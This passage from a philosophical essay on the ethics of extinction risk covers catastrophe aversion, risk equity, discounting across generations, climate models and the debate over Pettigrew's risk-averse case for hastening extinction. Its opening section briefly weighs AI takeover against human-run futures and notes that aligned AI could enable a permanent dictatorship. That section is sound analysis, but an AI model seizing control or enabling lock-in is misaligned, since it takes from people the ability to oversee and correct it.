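So a takeover could be much better or much worse than an empty planet. The figures exclude the people alive at the time. Anyone the AI systems killed would lose as much as if an asteroid had killed them, however well the AI systems went on to live.

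The Forethought essay raises a problem for people who want to prevent extinction because they think nothing else has predictable effects on the far future. An AI takeover mostly changes who runs civilisation, so calling it bad for the long term requires judging that AI would run it worse than people would. Someone who trusts that judgement has little reason to refuse to compare human-run futures, such as a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China.

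### Solving alignment would not be enough

Solving alignment would not by itself guarantee a good future. The argument for lock-in depends on alignment being solved, because the power that wanted to preserve its constitution began by building an AGI that would reliably enforce it. A would-be dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders, but perfectly obedient AI would remove that obstacle. Better alignment could therefore make an AI takeover less likely and a permanent dictatorship more likely. If it removed a 10% chance of takeover but raised the chance of dictatorship from 5% to 10%, and both outcomes were equally bad, half the benefit would be lost.

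Gradual loss of control could also happen, since it requires only that AI systems do what their users ask while the users compete. Even a world that escaped all these disasters might waste most of its opportunities. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that a future much better than the present could still fall far short of the best one possible. He personally estimates that events this century will determine about a third of the variance in the value of the future, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate depends on lock-in being fairly likely.

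Much depends on whether people can still change the systems' goals. If they can, each generation can correct the mistakes of the one before, though it can also undo what that generation got right. The generations' fates are then less closely linked, and the people who build the first powerful systems have less control over what happens to everyone after them.

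## Is one loss shared by all worse than the same losses spread out?

Even when only the ten islands are at stake, not everyone agrees with the total view that the volcanoes and the asteroid are equally bad. Some would choose the volcanoes to avoid the risk of losing everyone at once, while others would choose the asteroid because it would never kill some islanders and spare the rest.

### Two aims that conflict

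In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney defined two aims a planner might have when managing dangers to the public. *Risk equity* is a preference for spreading risks evenly over people, and is ex ante because it concerns each person's chance of dying. *Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for many small losses over one rare large loss with the same expected size, and is ex post because it concerns how many people actually die.

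Keeney proved that these aims always conflict when people's risks are independent. Suppose a planner can sacrifice one person to save 99 others, or expose all 100 to an independent 1% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Sacrificing one person is as unfair as possible, but it guarantees that only one person dies. Sharing the risk equally is fair, but it creates a 26% chance that two or more people die.

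The variance shows where the conflict comes from. If person i has a chance pᵢ of dying and the risks are independent, the variance of the number of deaths is

Σpᵢ − Σpᵢ².

Shifting risk from someone in more danger to someone in less danger leaves Σpᵢ unchanged but reduces Σpᵢ², so the variance rises. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.99.

The dangers that could end humanity are correlated across people. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich extend Keeney's result to correlated risks. They call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but spreads the probability further towards the extremes. Any planner who thinks each additional death is worse than the last will prefer the less catastrophic distribution.

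The main example has two people, one with a 1/2 chance of dying and the other with a 1/4 chance. Each person's chance stays the same throughout, and only the link between the two risks changes.

| Link between the two risks | Neither dies | Exactly one dies | Both die | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never die together | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| They die together as often as possible | 4/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 | 0.58 |

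The expected number of deaths is 0.75 in every row. Let h(d) be how bad it is for d people to die, and q the chance that both die. With the individual risks fixed, the expected badness is a constant plus

q × [h(2) − 2h(1) + h(0)].

If the second death is worse than the first, the bracket is positive and a larger q is worse. For two people, a higher correlation, a higher chance that both die and a more catastrophic distribution are equivalent.

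Changing how the risks are correlated can also avoid Keeney's conflict. Suppose the planner equalises the two risks at 3/8 each. If the two people never die together, there is a 6/8 chance that exactly one dies and a 2/8 chance that neither does, which is both fairer and less catastrophic than the independent case in the table. If they always live or die together, the chance that both die is 3/8, which is fairer but more catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system, which would even out the risks of good and bad drivers, but a software fault might make every car crash on the same day.

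With more than two people, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how catastrophic a danger is. Suppose three people each have a 50% chance of dying, and the fates of any two are uncorrelated. If the risks are independent, there is a 12.5% chance that all three die. But that chance could also be zero, if there is a 75% chance that exactly two die and a 25% chance that nobody does. It could be as high as 25%, if exactly one person dies the rest of the time. So evidence that the fates of any two refuges or planets are uncorrelated would not be enough to work out how likely humanity is to lose them all.

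The extreme cases are still clear. For the ten islands, the asteroid gives the most catastrophic distribution possible, and always losing exactly one island gives the least catastrophic.

A planner might, for example, measure the badness of a disaster by the square of the number of islands lost. The expected badness is then 10 for the asteroid and 1.9 for the volcanoes. This planner would still prefer the volcanoes if the asteroid had only a 3% chance of striking, although every islander would then be much safer facing the asteroid. That choice violates the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's theorem, and it will seem perverse to anyone who thinks a planner should serve the people at risk.

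### What people choose

Most experiments don't find catastrophe aversion, though it may seem like common sense. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) review people's choices between risks to others. Of the 19 results they list, 13 point to the opposite preference, which they call catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

In one study of several hundred students, more than 70% preferred reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person to reducing the frequency of accidents that kill 300, although reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. In another study, which asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

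Some of the answers vary between studies and with the wording of the question. When researchers asked people whether to sacrifice one person or expose 100 people to a 1% risk each, 100 out of 118 approved of the sacrifice, but in a later study, 42 out of 53 preferred to share the risk. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When the options described how many would die, 78% of people chose a gamble in which either all 600 or nobody would die. When the same options described how many would be saved, 72% chose the certain outcome.

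It's also hard to tell whether people accept catastrophes or just dislike unfairness. One study asked 53 participants how a planner should divide a limited supply of medicine among 100 islanders. The planner could give everyone the same dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one participant chose equal doses. That choice makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic, as Keeney's theorem implies, but the participants also judged it fairer, and they may have chosen it only for that reason.

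Two of the three results in favour of catastrophe aversion come from unusual settings. In one study, the participants were 22 senior French administrators responsible for local safety. In the other, participants answered questions about nuclear accidents, which people tend to dread more than road accidents.

All of this is weak evidence about extinction, because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. People may also find it hard to feel the difference between large numbers, which psychologists call psychophysical numbing. If so, someone who fails to treat a million deaths as a thousand times worse than a thousand deaths may be making a mistake rather than expressing a considered preference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths. He would prioritize the first, because losing most of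 a country's population does far more than a million times the damage of losing 200 people, but he worries that many governments would prioritize the second.

Official practice is divided on whether a shared loss is worse. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life, so the result is the same whether people die together or separately. The judge Richard Posner used this method to value preventing extinction in the year 2100. He multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each, a figure he set high to reflect the horror of extinction, to get $336 quadrillion. The calculation leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

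Several European countries apply a form of catastrophe aversion to industrial accidents by requiring large accidents to be disproportionately rare. Under the strictest rules, accidents that kill at least 100 people might have to be 100 times rarer than those that kill at least ten. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical foundation.

### Is it fairer if everyone shares the loss?

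In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft. They know that one is defective, but not which one. Each person has a 25% chance of dying however they split up. Schelling thought they should fly together, because then nobody would be left to mourn the others. The president and vice-president of the United States, however, travel separately so that one can govern if the other dies.

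Both arguments depend on what happens to survivors. Extinction leaves no mourners, which is what makes flying together attractive. It also leaves nobody to carry on, which is what makes flying together dangerous for a government. Someone who ranks prospects by expected value can accept both arguments by counting grief and the loss of successors as further losses.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has a different objection to spreading losses out. He argues that an outcome where some people live and others die is unfair even if nobody grieves. In a 2010 paper, he proposes replacing each possible outcome with its *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome. The planner then takes the expected value of these levels.

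Suppose living is worth 1 and dying 0 when the coin decides the fates of Ann and Ben, and the planner finds the equivalent by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the result. If only one of them lives, the average of the square roots is 1/2, so the outcome is only as good as one in which each had 1/4. The expected value of the equivalent is 1/4 if the coin decides which of them lives and 1/2 if it decides whether both live or both die, so the planner prefers that they share a fate.

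For the ten islands, the same method values the asteroid at 0.9 and the volcanoes at about 0.82. The planner would even accept an asteroid with an 18% chance of killing everyone rather than volcanoes that give each islander a 10% chance of dying. So aversion to unequal outcomes can also violate the Pareto condition, in the opposite direction from catastrophe aversion. A defender could reply that the islanders prefer the volcanoes only because none of them knows who will be unlucky, while the planner knows that there will probably be losers. But it would be strange to protect the losers by nearly doubling everyone's chance of dying.

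Giving priority to the worse off does not by itself lead to this result. Rheinberger and Treich show that a planner who gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, and then adds up everyone's weighted well-being, is indifferent between the two coin tosses. The planner has a preference about shared fates only if the value of one person's well-being depends on how others fare in the same outcome. That dependence is controversial because it can make whether a policy is good depend on the well-being of people the policy doesn't affect.

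Fleurbaey's argument is also harder to apply to generations than to islands. An early death leaves someone worse off than the people who survive, but it's much less clear that a person who never exists is worse off than anyone. If each person's risk of death is held fixed, his method gives a reason to consider a disaster less bad if it kills everyone alive than if it kills only some of them, but no obvious reason to welcome the absence of later generations.

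### Dying in company

In *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009) argue that a society may care how many others each person dies with, as well as about people's individual risks and the distribution of the number of deaths. They suggest, for example, that it might be better for soldiers to patrol a dangerous area together than separately, because death is easier to face in company.

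They illustrate this with a factory that has five workers and four shifts. Each shift has a 1/8 chance of an accident that kills everyone present, and at most one accident happens. Three rosters are possible.

| Roster | Risk of dying alone | Risk of dying with two others |
|---|---|---|
| A | Worker 1: 1/4 | Workers 2 and 3: 1/8 each; workers 4 and 5: 1/4 each |
| B | Workers 2 and 3: 1/8 each | Workers 1, 4 and 5: 1/4 each |
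| C | Workers 1 and 3: 1/8 each | Workers 1 and 2: 1/8 each; workers 4 and 5: 1/4 each |

Each worker's total risk is the same under every roster, and so is the distribution of deaths, with a 1/4 chance that one worker dies and a 1/4 chance that three die. But roster A puts the whole risk of dying alone on one worker, while C divides it between two. Roster C also spreads the risk of dying with two others more evenly than B does. Gajdos and colleagues therefore rank C first, and they rank A last if dying alone is bad enough.

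In their theory, it matters how many people someone dies with, but not which people. They intend the theory for societies whose members don't differ in any relevant way, and they acknowledge that it would be worse for a child's two parents to die together than for two strangers to die together.

Extinction in a single disaster would spread this kind of risk evenly, since everyone alive would die together. It is doubtful that dying together would be a comfort. A soldier who dies with a whole patrol may still hope that a family, a country or a cause will outlast the war, and extinction would take away that hope. Any comfort would also be limited to people alive at the time.

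### Catastrophe aversion across generations

The total number of generations can be more or less uncertain, although generations can't be lost one at a time as islands can. A catastrophe-averse planner would prefer the certainty of 100 generations to an even chance of none or 200.

In 2008 the economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber showed how a planner could have this preference and still treat all generations equally. Like Harsanyi, they assume that the planner maximises the expected value of some number. But they apply the Pareto condition, which requires the planner to respect everyone's prospects, only when people's risks are independent. The planner can therefore still care whether Ann and Ben share one coin toss or have one each.

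They add two more axioms. One is impartiality, under which exchanging the well-being of two generations makes no difference to the value of a history. The other is stationarity, under which the ranking of possible futures depends neither on the date nor on what happened to past generations. These conditions lead to the function

U = (1/ε)(1 − ∏(1 − εu)),

where u is the well-being of a generation and ∏ means that the planner multiplies together the terms (1 − εu) for all the generations. A generation that never lives has a u of zero, so it doesn't affect the product. The number ε measures catastrophe aversion, and εu must be less than 1. As ε approaches zero, U approaches the ordinary sum of well-being.

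With two generations, the function becomes

U = u₁ + u₂ − εu₁u₂.

If ε is positive, the last term makes a good life worth less when there is another good life. The function works the same way for individuals. If Ann's life and Ben's are each worth 1, the outcome where both live is worth 2 − ε. A coin toss that decides whether both live or both die has an expected value of 1 − ε/2, while one that decides which of them lives has an expected value of 1. So the planner prefers the second toss, which separates their fates. A negative ε would reverse the preference.

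The product is also why the function satisfies the axioms. When risks are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values, so only each person's expected well-being matters, as the restricted Pareto condition requires. Past generations multiply the value of every possible future by the same factor, so they don't affect how the futures rank. Keeney's conflict remains, because making two independent risks more equal increases the expected value of u₁u₂, which the planner subtracts.

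### How a tiny risk produces a large discount rate

Suppose every generation that lives has the same well-being u, and the line faces a chance p of extinction before each one. Bommier and Zuber's planner then discounts the well-being of later generations at a rate per generation of

ρ = p + (1 − p)εu.

If the extinction risk p is 0.1% per generation and εu is 1%, ρ is about 1.1%. The p in this formula is the usual allowance for extinction, which economists have made since Dasgupta and Heal. The rest of ρ comes from catastrophe aversion and hardly depends on p. If p were only one in a million, ρ would still be just over 1%.

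Such a small danger can matter so much, even to a planner who treats generations equally, because the planner cares more about well-being in short histories than in long ones. In a history where exactly T generations live, one extra unit of well-being for any of them is worth (1 − εu)^(T−1). This is the same for all T generations, so the planner doesn't favour early ones within a history. But with εu at 1%, the extra unit is worth 0.91 if ten generations live and only 0.00004 if a thousand do.

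Improvements therefore matter mostly in histories that end early, and only early generations live in those. Making p ten times smaller makes every early ending about ten times less likely. This gives the planner less reason to improve anyone's well-being, but the reduction is nearly proportional for the first generation and the hundredth, so the discount rate barely changes. If the planner knew exactly when humanity would end, it would not discount later generations, because every generation before that date would count the same.

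Bommier and Zuber thus reconcile discounting with equal treatment, since no generation counts for less because of when it is born. But anyone who objects to discounting because it neglects the distant future will have much the same objection here. If u is 1, ε is 0.01 and p is 0.1%, humanity can expect 999 more generations, and the planner would exchange that prospect for a guarantee of 239 generations followed by certain extinction.

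### Does catastrophe aversion favour prevention?

Rheinberger and Treich show in a simple model that a catastrophe-averse planner will make more effort than a utilitarian one when each person stands to lose a fixed amount and effort can reduce that loss. Bommier and Zuber's function doesn't generally support the same conclusion for extinction.

When well-being and the risk are constant, the expected value of the future is

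W = (1 − p)u/ρ.

With u at 1 and ε at 0.01, permanently cutting p from 0.1% to 0.05% raises W from about 90.9 to 95.2. Without catastrophe aversion, the same change raises it from 999 to 1,999. The function that makes the planner dislike gambling with humanity's survival also limits how much a history can be worth, in this case to 100, however long it lasts. The planner already expects to get most of that, so making humanity safer adds little.

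Comparing the gains of 4.3 and 1,000 may be misleading, because a unit of W doesn't mean the same thing to both planners. It is fairer to compare how much of the first generation's well-being each would give up to reduce the risk. The table counts that generation's total well-being as 1, and includes a third planner who adds up well-being but discounts it by an extra 1% per generation simply because it comes later.

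| Planner | Halve the risk for one generation | Halve it permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, no extra discounting | 0.5 | about 1,000 |
| Catastrophe-averse, ε = 0.01 | 0.5 | about 48 |
| Total view, 1% extra discounting | 0.05 | about 4.3 |

Catastrophe aversion doesn't change how much first-generation well-being a planner would give up for a one-off reduction in extinction risk. It makes both survival and the first generation's well-being worth about eleven times less to the planner, so the rate of exchange between them stays the same. This is also true in a time of perils. If the risk is 10% now and 0.01% for every later generation, a catastrophe-averse planner and one who simply adds up well-being would both give up about 560 times the first generation's well-being to halve the present risk.

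The catastrophe-averse planner has a reason to be cautious about paying for prevention. A sacrifice is worst if it fails, because the generation that made it may then be one of the few that ever live. Economists have similarly found that people who dislike risk don't always spend more on preventing accidents, since someone who pays for prevention and has the accident anyway ends up with the worst outcome.

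Catastrophe aversion cuts the value of a permanent reduction in risk to about a twentieth, because most of the benefit comes from protecting later generations against later dangers, and the planner discounts that benefit.

Catastrophe aversion can still raise the priority of survival relative to other ways of helping the future. Without it, raising every generation's well-being by 1% is worth about 20 times as much as halving the risk of extinction once. With ε at 0.01, the same improvement in well-being is worth only 1.8 times as much as halving the risk. A catastrophe-averse planner puts little value on making a long and happy history slightly happier, and cares relatively more about preventing humanity from ending soon.

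### The case of climate collapse

Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013) seem to contradict all this in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*. They find that catastrophe aversion calls for a much stricter climate policy than the standard economic model does. In that model, the planner adds up well-being but discounts future well-being simply because it comes later.

In their model, greenhouse gases raise the chance of an irreversible collapse that nobody can prepare for. They choose ε so that the catastrophe-averse planner and the standard one would accept the same long-run interest rate if policy couldn't affect the danger. The two then make almost identical plans. But once cutting emissions can reduce the danger, they disagree sharply. Along a steady path, the catastrophe-averse planner would pay

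1 + θ/μ

times as much for a small reduction in the present hazard, where θ is the standard planner's rate of pure time preference and μ is the hazard rate. With θ at 1% and μ at 0.1%, this is 11, which is the ratio between the last two rows of the table.

The simulations use a θ of 1.5% per year, a common choice in climate economics, and a collapse that leaves people with about 15% of their initial consumption. When the danger is low, the standard planner hardly departs from business as usual, while the catastrophe-averse planner cuts emissions enough to keep atmospheric carbon below twice its pre-industrial level. When the danger from pollution is 100 times greater, the catastrophe-averse planner immediately gives up about 40% of output to reduce emissions. The standard planner's response to this high danger is close to the catastrophe-averse planner's response to the low one, so switching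 from the standard planner to the catastrophe-averse one has about the same effect as multiplying the danger from pollution by 100.

That result depends on the standard planner's impatience. When Bommier and colleagues lower θ to 0.1% and adjust ε to match, the standard planner becomes much stricter while the catastrophe-averse one changes little, so the two choose almost the same policy. So people who already reject pure time preference, as most longtermists do, can't expect catastrophe aversion to strengthen the case for prevention as much. It mainly offers an alternative to people who accept market interest rates as a guide to policy but think the resulting plans give too little weight to extinction. Bommier and colleagues claim only that economists shouldn't rule out catastrophe aversion for convenience, not that their own model is the right one.

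*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) compares climate policies without using pure time preference. It values a history by multiplying people's average well-being, measured from a minimum acceptable level, by N^β, where N is the number of people who ever live. This is a version of the total view if β is 1, and only the average matters if β is 0. Any β between 0 and 1 makes the planner averse to risk in N. For example, with β at 0.5 and average well-being fixed at 1, 100 people for certain are worth 10, while an even chance of none or 200 is worth about 7.

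The danger of extinction affects the choice of policy more than ordinary climate damage does. But a planner with a lower β, who is more averse to that gamble, also places less value on a larger population and so tends to choose a weaker policy. In one set of results, the background risk of extinction is 0.1% per year, and each degree of warming above 1°C adds one in ten million to that risk. The planner then prefers limiting warming to 2°C rather than 3°C only if β is at least 0.9. If each degree adds one in a million, a β of 0.4 is enough. If each degree adds at least one in 100,000, the planner prefers the 2°C limit at every value of β tested, including 0.

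## Does risk aversion count against betting on the long future?

A catastrophe-averse planner dislikes gambling with humanity's survival because an extra generation adds less value to a long history than to a short one. Someone can also dislike such gambles while believing that every good life adds the same value. *Risk-weighted expected utility*, a decision rule the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in 2013, allows for this by letting an agent give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

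To apply the rule, list the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, and let pₖ be the chance of getting at least uₖ. Then

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

To value a gamble, the agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the value of each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting that improvement. The *risk function* r describes the agent's attitude to risk, and rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of the improvement's value.

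Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 50, but under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² it is worth only 25. The rule therefore allows her to choose the 49, which seems reasonable.

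### One gamble or a thousand

Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of saving all of 1,000 people and a 90% chance of saving nobody. It saves 100 people in expectation, but with r(p) = p² it is worth only 0.1² × 1,000 = 10. If each person instead has an independent 10% chance of being saved, the programme is worth about 95, because the number saved will almost always be between 70 and 130.

Squaring a probability p gives the chance that two separate attempts both succeed, so the rule values a gamble at the expected result of the worse of two attempts. Two attempts at the independent programme give similar totals, and the worse one is only slightly below 100. If the all-or-nothing programme is attempted twice, at least one attempt will almost certainly save nobody.

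This penalty for a shared fate appears only if the planner adds up the people saved before applying the risk function. If the planner applies it to each person first, each person's 10% chance is worth 0.01, and both programmes total 10.

The penalty is also much smaller when success is likely. On the ten islands, the same planner values the survivors at 8.1 islands under the asteroid and 8.5 under the volcanoes, while the expected number is 9 in both cases. The rule most heavily discounts small chances of very large gains, and many longtermists describe the value of the far future in those terms.

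### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that works to prevent extinction, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works for a painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year lived with extraordinary pleasure. The last column shows the weight each outcome gets if r(p) = p^1.5.

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
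| Long happy future: ten billion people at a time for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long miserable future | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Either donation changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities rise or fall in proportion. By expected value, giving to the Happy Future Fund gains about a billion units and giving to the Quiet End Foundation loses about as many. With the risk function in the table, the ranking reverses, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation gains about nine million units. This degree of risk aversion isn't extreme. With it, the birdwatcher would value an even chance of seeing 100 species or none about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

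The long miserable future gets a weight only 1.5 times its probability, while the weight of the long happy future falls about 300-fold. That fall depends on a shared fate, in which either all 10^19 happy years happen or none do. If each year of life were independently happy or miserable, with the same probabilities, the total would be close to its expected value of about 10^14, and risk aversion would hardly matter.

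The argument works only if some possible outcome is worse than extinction. Otherwise, preventing extinction moves probability from the worst outcome to better ones, which is an improvement under any risk function. The long happy future must also be very unlikely. With Pettigrew's utilities and r(p) = p^k, preventing extinction is better roughly whenever the chance of the long happy future, raised to the power k, exceeds the chance of the long miserable one.

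Suppose the happy future stays 100 times as likely as the miserable one. With k at 1.5, survival ranks above extinction if the happy future's chance is above about one in 10,000. The threshold rises to 1% when k is 2. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. That corresponds to a k of about 2.6, at which a 6% chance of a long happy future is still enough. Many longtermists would put the chance higher, so they could be quite risk averse and still want to prevent extinction.

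Pettigrew finds that the ranking does not change with the probability of extinction, or even with large changes in how much a donation achieves. It can reverse if art and science make the happy future more valuable without making the miserable one worse. With k at 1.5, this happens when the happy future's value is multiplied by about 2.5, but with k at 1.6 it takes a factor of about eight. The ranking can also reverse if both charities spend some of their money on making any future better.

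Pettigrew offers the argument as a challenge to longtermists, not as a recommendation to hasten extinction. He hopes it won't lead anyone to change where they donate, and admits he doesn't know what conclusion to draw.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example. Eight hikers are on a dangerous mountain, roped together so that a fall would badly injure them all. The leader can't consult the others, but she knows that five would take the risk to reach the summit and three would rather descend. Pettigrew thinks she should lead the group down, which suggests that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them.

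Buchak thinks that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them using the most risk-averse attitude within reason. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to evidence about people's actual attitudes, and suggests averaging everyone's risk functions, with more weight on those of cautious people. Experiments find that most people are risk averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a risk-neutral donor may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

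Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think the intuition about the hikers is better explained by a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent, though they don't claim that there really is such a duty. It would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. This explanation doesn't help longtermists much, since future people can't consent to the risk of a miserable life.

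Their deeper objection is a dilemma about attitudes to risk. If a person's attitude to risk is only a judgement about how to pursue their goals, other people have little reason to adopt it when promoting that person's interests, unless they are acting as an elected representative or legal proxy. But if it reflects what is good for the person, it conflicts with impartiality. Suppose a draw from 100 tickets decides how much Ann and Ben benefit under each of two policies, and both people have the risk function r(p) = p².

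| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Tickets 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A: Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy A: Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B: Ann | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy B: Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ann values her prospects at 1 under policy A and about 0.98 under policy B. Ben values his at 0.0005 under policy A and 0.0004 under policy B, so both prefer policy A. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two policies provide the same pair of benefits and differ only in who gets which. An impartial planner seems to have no reason to prefer either policy, and could hardly justify making a third person worse off to get policy A. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that if Buchak's rule correctly describes rational preferences, those preferences probably don't reflect people's interests.

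Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses a similar case to argue instead that anyone who takes respect for people's attitudes to risk seriously should choose policy A, because both Ann and Ben would choose it. Mogensen works out each person's risk-weighted prospects and then adds them up, whereas Pettigrew adds up well-being first. Under Mogensen's order, a shared fate carries no penalty, as in the example of the two programmes.

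Pettigrew replied that a planner needs to justify only the choice of risk function to the people affected, not the final decision. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. A planner who chose policy B could not justify it to Ann and Ben by saying that B does as well as A on the total under their own risk function, because that would be true under any risk function. And someone who cares only about how good outcomes are has no reason to prefer A. Respect for risk attitudes must therefore come from some other part of morality, but Pettigrew's argument is aimed at people who want only to bring about the best outcomes.

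### People who may never exist

Mogensen's method doesn't work for the long-run future, because a person's risk-weighted prospects depend on their well-being in every possible outcome, and in some outcomes most future people never exist. He considers three ways around this problem.

The planner could count only people who are certain to exist. This is coherent, but it makes respect for risk attitudes almost irrelevant to the long-run future.

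Another option is to give people who never exist a well-being of zero. Mogensen finds this not credible, since someone who doesn't exist has no level of well-being, just as they have no height. It would also make extinction look better than survival even if nearly everyone who lived would be happy. Any particular possible person has only a minute chance of living, and the squares of such chances are so small that even vast numbers of likely happy lives would add almost nothing to the sum. A small chance of misery would count at about double its probability.

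The third option is to work out people's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists, add them up, and then apply the risk function again to the different possible populations. Mogensen shows how this goes wrong with an example about three people, where the risk function is p² and each of three states has a one-third chance:

- In state 1, Afryea has a well-being of 4 and Csaba has 0. Beom-seok never exists.
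- In state 2, Afryea has 10, and Beom-seok and Csaba each have 0.
- In state 3, Afryea has 0 and Beom-seok has 10. Csaba never exists.

The method values this prospect at 6.67. If only state 3 changes, so that Csaba exists there with a well-being of 1, the value falls to 4.56, even though nobody is worse off and someone gains a life worth living. States 2 and 3 then contain the same population, so the method counts the variation in each person's well-being between them as a risk and lowers the value, even though the total is at least 10 in both. Mogensen knows of no method that avoids such results while respecting people's attitudes to risk when the population is fixed.

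Future people's attitudes to risk may also depend on our choices. This is a version of the *non-identity problem*, which arises because many decisions affect who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child now, in turbulent times, or a different child later, in stable ones. Suppose the earlier child has an even chance of a life worth 100 or 0 and will grow up timid, with r(p) = p². The later child is certain of a life worth 50 but will grow up bold, with r(p) = √p. The timid child would value the gamble at 25 and prefer the safe life, while the bold child would value it at about 71 and prefer the gamble. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude implies that the parent should have chosen differently.

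Judging each option by the attitudes of the people it would create is a natural response, but it can favour a worse option. Suppose a parent must choose between raising a child in a suburb, where children grow up timid about risk, and in a city, where they grow up bold. The child will face the same gamble in either place, but life in the suburb is better by one unit however the gamble turns out. The suburb still scores only 26 by the attitudes of a child raised there, while the city scores about 71 by the attitudes of a child raised in the city, so the parent would have to choose the city.

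Pettigrew suggests being risk averse at least when every population that might exist would be risk averse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that this condition will hold in practice, and point out that the puzzles return if some populations would be more risk averse than others. A donor could avoid the puzzles by using one risk function for every option, but would then have to justify that function by something other than the affected people's attitudes to risk.

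### Would hastening extinction avoid the worst?

Even a very risk-averse donor may have better ways to prevent a long miserable future than ending humanity. In Pettigrew's example, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of that future by only about one in a trillion. If work against permanent totalitarianism achieved the same reduction without making extinction more likely, it would be better under any risk function, because the probability would move to outcomes at least as good as extinction. Such work would also be easier to support and might help people alive today.

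Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that nobody could realistically bring about a quiet end to humanity. A voluntary movement would need everyone to stop having children. Any other method would probably be violent, and a failed attempt could leave the survivors with more war, more poverty and less cooperation, which would make a long, miserable future more likely.

Buchak's rule also has a strange implication about waiting. Suppose we can end civilisation on our planet now or later, and another planet will develop its own. There is a 70% chance that every civilisation becomes a utopia worth 100, and a 30% chance that every one becomes a dystopia worth −100. An empty planet is worth 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on a single planet is worth −2, so the rule favours leaving both planets empty. If we wait, there is a 50% chance that we can reach the other planet and prevent its civilisation.

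The rule ranks ending our civilisation now (−2) above waiting (−15.5), even though waiting might let us avoid a gamble that the rule condemns. Waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this ranking is a good enough reason to reject the rule. The result does show that avoiding risk is a different aim from avoiding suffering, because avoiding suffering would be a reason to wait.

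### Aversion to making no difference

Many donors worry less about how the future will turn out than about whether their own money will achieve anything. These attitudes can lead to opposite choices. Recall the tetanus vaccination campaign, which is almost certain to save about 5,000 of ten million people, and the work on the dam, which has a one in 2,000 chance of saving all ten million. With r(p) = p², their values in lives are as follows:

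| | Vaccination | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Risk aversion about how many people live | about 5,020 | about 9,990 |
| Risk aversion about the difference one makes | about 4,960 | 2.5 |

Someone who is risk averse about what happens to people values the dam work almost twice as much, because a burst dam is the worst outcome, but someone who is risk averse about their own contribution gives the work almost no value. Reducing extinction risk is like working on the dam, since all later generations depend on the same event, and any one donor will almost certainly make no difference to whether it happens.

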